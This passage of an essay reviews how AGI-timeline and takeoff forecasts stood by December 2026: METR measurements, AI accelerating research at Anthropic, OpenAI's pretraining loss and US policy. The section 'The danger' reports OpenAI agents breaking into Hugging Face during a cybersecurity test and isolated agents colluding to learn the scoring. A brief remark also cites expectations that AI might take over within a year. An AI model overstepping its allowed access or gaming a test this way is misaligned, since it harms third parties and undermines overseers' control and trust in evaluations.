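Some people held the view Krishnan rejected, even in its narrow form. On 31 August Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said things were still "pretty well on track" for companies to be able to build very powerful AI by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz disagreed with Clark and was surprised that he hadn't changed his mind. Even if Krishnan was answering people like Clark, "proven" was too strong.

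Mowshowitz compared the sceptics to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is growing and decides in 1911 that it was a false alarm. The comparison shows that a delay doesn't refute a warning. But he chose a warning that came true, and someone who kept predicting a war that never arrived could have used the same defence. That defence helps only if the person giving the warning says roughly how much time must pass before it should be judged wrong.

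### Would a fast takeoff show up in advance?

Miles, Hashim and Lovely all relied on the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known doomer, thinks a smooth trend is little evidence of whether takeoff will be fast. He argued this in a 2021 written discussion with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in a single year. He thought very powerful AI would already be changing the world before anyone had incredibly powerful AI.

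Yudkowsky replied with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. He wrote that an almost-critical pile came before the critical one, but only by an hour, and that it produced very little power. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999, a reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Raising the factor from 0.999 to 1.001 takes an improvement of only a fifth of a percent.

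For AI, the multiplication factor would correspond to how much further improvement each improvement produces once AI is doing the research. If GPT-5 was like a slightly larger pile that was still below the threshold, then Yudkowsky would also have expected the steady, competitive progress that reassured Sacks.

One objection is that a theory like this may be impossible to test. If sudden jumps support a fast takeoff and smooth progress doesn't count against it, nothing that happens before takeoff can show it's wrong. Christiano made a version of this complaint. He kept pressing Yudkowsky for forecasts on which they would differ, and thought Yudkowsky's view predicted ordinary events in AI badly. Yudkowsky could answer that two theories can make the same predictions up to the threshold and still differ about what follows. That is logically fine, but then he can't claim ordinary AI progress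 as support for his view either.

The nuclear example suggests a better answer. The Chicago physicists measured the neutrons as they added each layer, so they could predict roughly when the pile would become critical. For AI, the closest equivalent is how much AI speeds up AI research, and believers in a fast takeoff could say in advance what figure would change their minds.

### The worry about Washington

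The critics wrote so much about one product launch partly because they feared what officials would conclude from it. Dave Kasten had already found people in Washington treating GPT-5 as a failure. The Financial Times then reported analysts' view that, with AGI "no longer considered a risk", Washington had turned to making sure American chips and models "rule the world". It also quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, saying it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications. The newspaper left out his next sentence, a warning that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, but added it after he complained.

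The most concrete worry was about the H20, an Nvidia chip that is much weaker than the company's best for training models but still very good at running them. Lovely wrote that Trump's decision to allow H20 sales to China came shortly after Sacks's post about doomers. But the decision came before GPT-5's launch, since Transformer was reporting the day after the launch that a backlog of licence applications was already delaying H20 shipments to China. The dates therefore don't support the suggestion that disappointment with GPT-5 contributed to the decision. After the launch, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their sales of such chips to China. According to Transformer, White House technology policy staff reportedly hadn't vetted that proposal, so their views on AGI may have had little to do with the deal.

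Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the chip sales, conceded that the administration had agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates, and that Sacks had started describing the AI race as a contest for market share, well before anyone had used GPT-5. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. He thought these officials had already decided on their policies and that GPT-5 was only their latest talking point. He still feared that it would help persuade the rest of the government to stop preparing for AGI.

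## How the disputed predictions stood by December 2026

Most of the forecasts disputed in August 2025 were for 2027 or later, so nobody could settle them by December 2026. But evidence from those sixteen months made short timelines look considerably more plausible than they had in the weeks after GPT-5's release. Researchers had also begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which the argument about takeoff mostly depends on.

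### Timelines

METR's time horizons grew until its tasks were too short to measure them. On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. GPT-5's revised horizon was about three and a half hours, a little over two doublings short of 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, horizons would reach 16 hours around the end of April 2026, and at one every seven months they would reach it in November. METR needed the warning in May, which suggests that the faster trend had continued.

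METR had seen no evidence of the levelling off that David Karpf had suspected. Karpf could still be right eventually, but METR's data so far could not be used to locate a ceiling. METR said that small differences in the data could produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling when fitting an S-curve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical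 arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised. Developers can reward a model for code that runs or a correct sum, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder.

Mathematics is the clearest case of progress where a computer can check the answer. In the summer of 2025, no model had yet solved the sixth olympiad problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. This would greatly impress someone who defines AGI by its best intellectual work, but anyone who requires AGI to match skilled people at most intellectual work could point to METR's judgement tasks.

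Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July they revised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but by less than "proven wrong" suggests. At 65% of the pace, its takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027, although they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

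Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The change came partly from new data on time horizons and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement that a horizon of one year at 80% reliability would be enough, instead of three years.

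A much larger change came in November, after METR's investigators had spent months inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the forecasters to conclude that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance three months earlier. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They used the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

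They tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
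| Keep only those runs of their full model that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on information from or about Anthropic, and METR's assessment influenced the final forecasts more than anything else did. The date in the last result also moved later when the forecasters added an estimate of how much AI had been helping in May. The group's dates moved later and then earlier again within about a year, so they can't be very precise. Still, the people Krishnan seemed to be answering had more evidence for short timelines in November 2026 than before GPT-5.

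Other people also changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but noted that there were many sceptics. In 2025, Mowshowitz himself had loosely guessed that AGI would arrive in 2031. By 9 November 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

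In August 2025, Jack Clark predicted that companies would be able to build very powerful AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that was now close. If he meant something like a superhuman AI researcher, he was probably too early, since even the forecasters who had just shortened their timelines expected one in 2027. A one-year miss on a sixteen-month forecast would be embarrassing for a company co-founder, but it would be little evidence that AGI was decades away.

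### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further. If METR is right, this is the most important evidence on takeoff since GPT-5, because the benchmark scores Sacks relied on couldn't measure the speed-up.

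Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whether a doubling of speed leads to a fast takeoff depends on whether it compounds, as Cotra (2026) made clear in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose progress runs at twice its old pace, so that a year's worth takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the total time never exceeds a year. If each step raises the pace by only a fifth, the first twelve months bring a little over two years' worth of progress, hardly more than without compounding. These numbers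 are invented, but they show why Cotra could write that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year while METR's estimate of the current speed remained fairly modest.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, if AI could plausibly explain the increase. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

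A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have been getting the same one-off benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to AI agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar change of pace in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the explanation some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models. Public data can't rule the explanation out, and if it's right, Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant instead of rising again.

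#### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining loss is calculated from the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, and a lower loss means better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Five months at the new rate matched about three years at the old one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

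Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed from these figures that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time had come from later stages of training and from reasoning. Gary Marcus was therefore right that something had stalled, but he was wrong to treat GPT-5 as decisive, because pretraining started improving quickly again about six months after its launch.

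He could reply that this wasn't simply a matter of bigger models, and that seems to be true at Anthropic, at least. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The sevenfold figure doesn't show that AI caused the improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce the same sudden drop. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of how OpenAI had measured loss, and OpenAI admitted that its test sample was small.

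Broader measures of capability didn't show the same break. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, but only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output when working through a problem, so a better pretrained model may not gain as much from reasoning.

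Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI hadn't significantly sped up the lab's progress, even though it wrote most of the lab's production code. That supports Ryan Greenblatt's warning that you can't tell much about productivity from the share of code AI writes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because DeepMind based it on internal measurements, and it's easy to exaggerate in an interview. Some labs may also have been getting much more out of AI than others.

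Paul Christiano had argued for a slow takeoff against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thought very rapid progress was close and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. He had expected the world economy to double over four years first, which requires growth of about 19% a year, but growth had been nowhere near that. If AI becomes powerful enough to take over before such a doubling, Yudkowsky will have been closer to the truth about takeoff.

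### How close the labs were

Sacks's observation that companies kept overtaking each other held up fairly well. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead for a while by accelerating in 2024, and Anthropic later accelerated and overtook it. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind.

A speed-up of 1.7 times would turn a three-month lead into about five months of progress at the old speed, which isn't a breakaway lead. A threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range for Anthropic's overall acceleration, would turn it into nine months, but rivals would presumably be speeding up too. So the close race was still compatible with what both sides expected to happen next.

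It had also become harder to see who was ahead. METR's public time horizons cover only released models, but OpenAI's loss data included an internal model that was clearly better than GPT-6.2, its latest public one. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could pull ahead without the public rankings showing it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thought it had secrets worth keeping. But Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, which would keep the race close.

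### The danger

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This is good evidence for one part of the doomers' case, that developers can't yet make capable AI reliably stay within the limits they set, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better score, not power over anyone, and breaking into a company's computers requires far less capability than defeating humanity would. The incident is a reason to worry more about what a much more capable system might do with an equally odd goal, but how much more depends on whether safety methods improve as quickly as the models.

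Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, still thought the doomers were wrong after that summer's rogue-agent incidents. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed him in October about what the incidents did and didn't show, and where he thought the real risks lay. His position shows that someone can accept the incidents as real without accepting the doomers' conclusion.

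Karpf remained sceptical too. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he conceded that insiders who warn of catastrophe believe what they say and aren't just doing marketing. But he saw no reason for anyone else to believe them, since nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist movement, which he regards with some scorn. He is right that sincerity isn't evidence, but his objection is weaker against a computer-checked proof or an actual break-in than against METR's assessment of Anthropic, because outsiders have to trust the people who saw the redacted material in that assessment.

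### Krishnan and the government in 2026

Krishnan kept criticising AI safety advocates in October 2025, and in December he said that AGI was "not a very useful concept". That fits badly with his earlier post, because if the concept is too vague to be useful, it's hard to see how a product launch could have proven anything about when AGI will arrive. He may have meant only that officials shouldn't base policy on it, which is easier to defend and probably closer to what he cared about all along.

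Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). In early July he told the Financial Times that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress and that Trump would never create one, according to *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026).

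But only weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Financial Times called this an "unprecedented intervention". Krishnan could oppose a permanent licensing system and accept an occasional emergency measure without contradicting himself. But companies may find it harder to plan around an official who can stop a launch without a standing procedure than around an agency with published rules. Krishnan also said the administration wasn't in the business of "picking winners and losers". South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) noted, however, that Trump had been considering whether the government should take stakes in AI companies when Krishnan's departure became public.

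These interventions show that the government found it couldn't treat the most advanced models as ordinary commercial products, which was a large part of what the critics had wanted it to accept in 2025. Officials could have reached that conclusion without believing AGI was imminent, since even a model far from AGI can threaten national security.

In September the administration was still attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics called these attacks themselves a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

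By late November, however, leading labs had agreed under the White House Accords to set standards and best practices for their systems' safety. Sam Altman hoped they would go further and accept common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Jared Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve but warned that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone could miss much of the progress that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.
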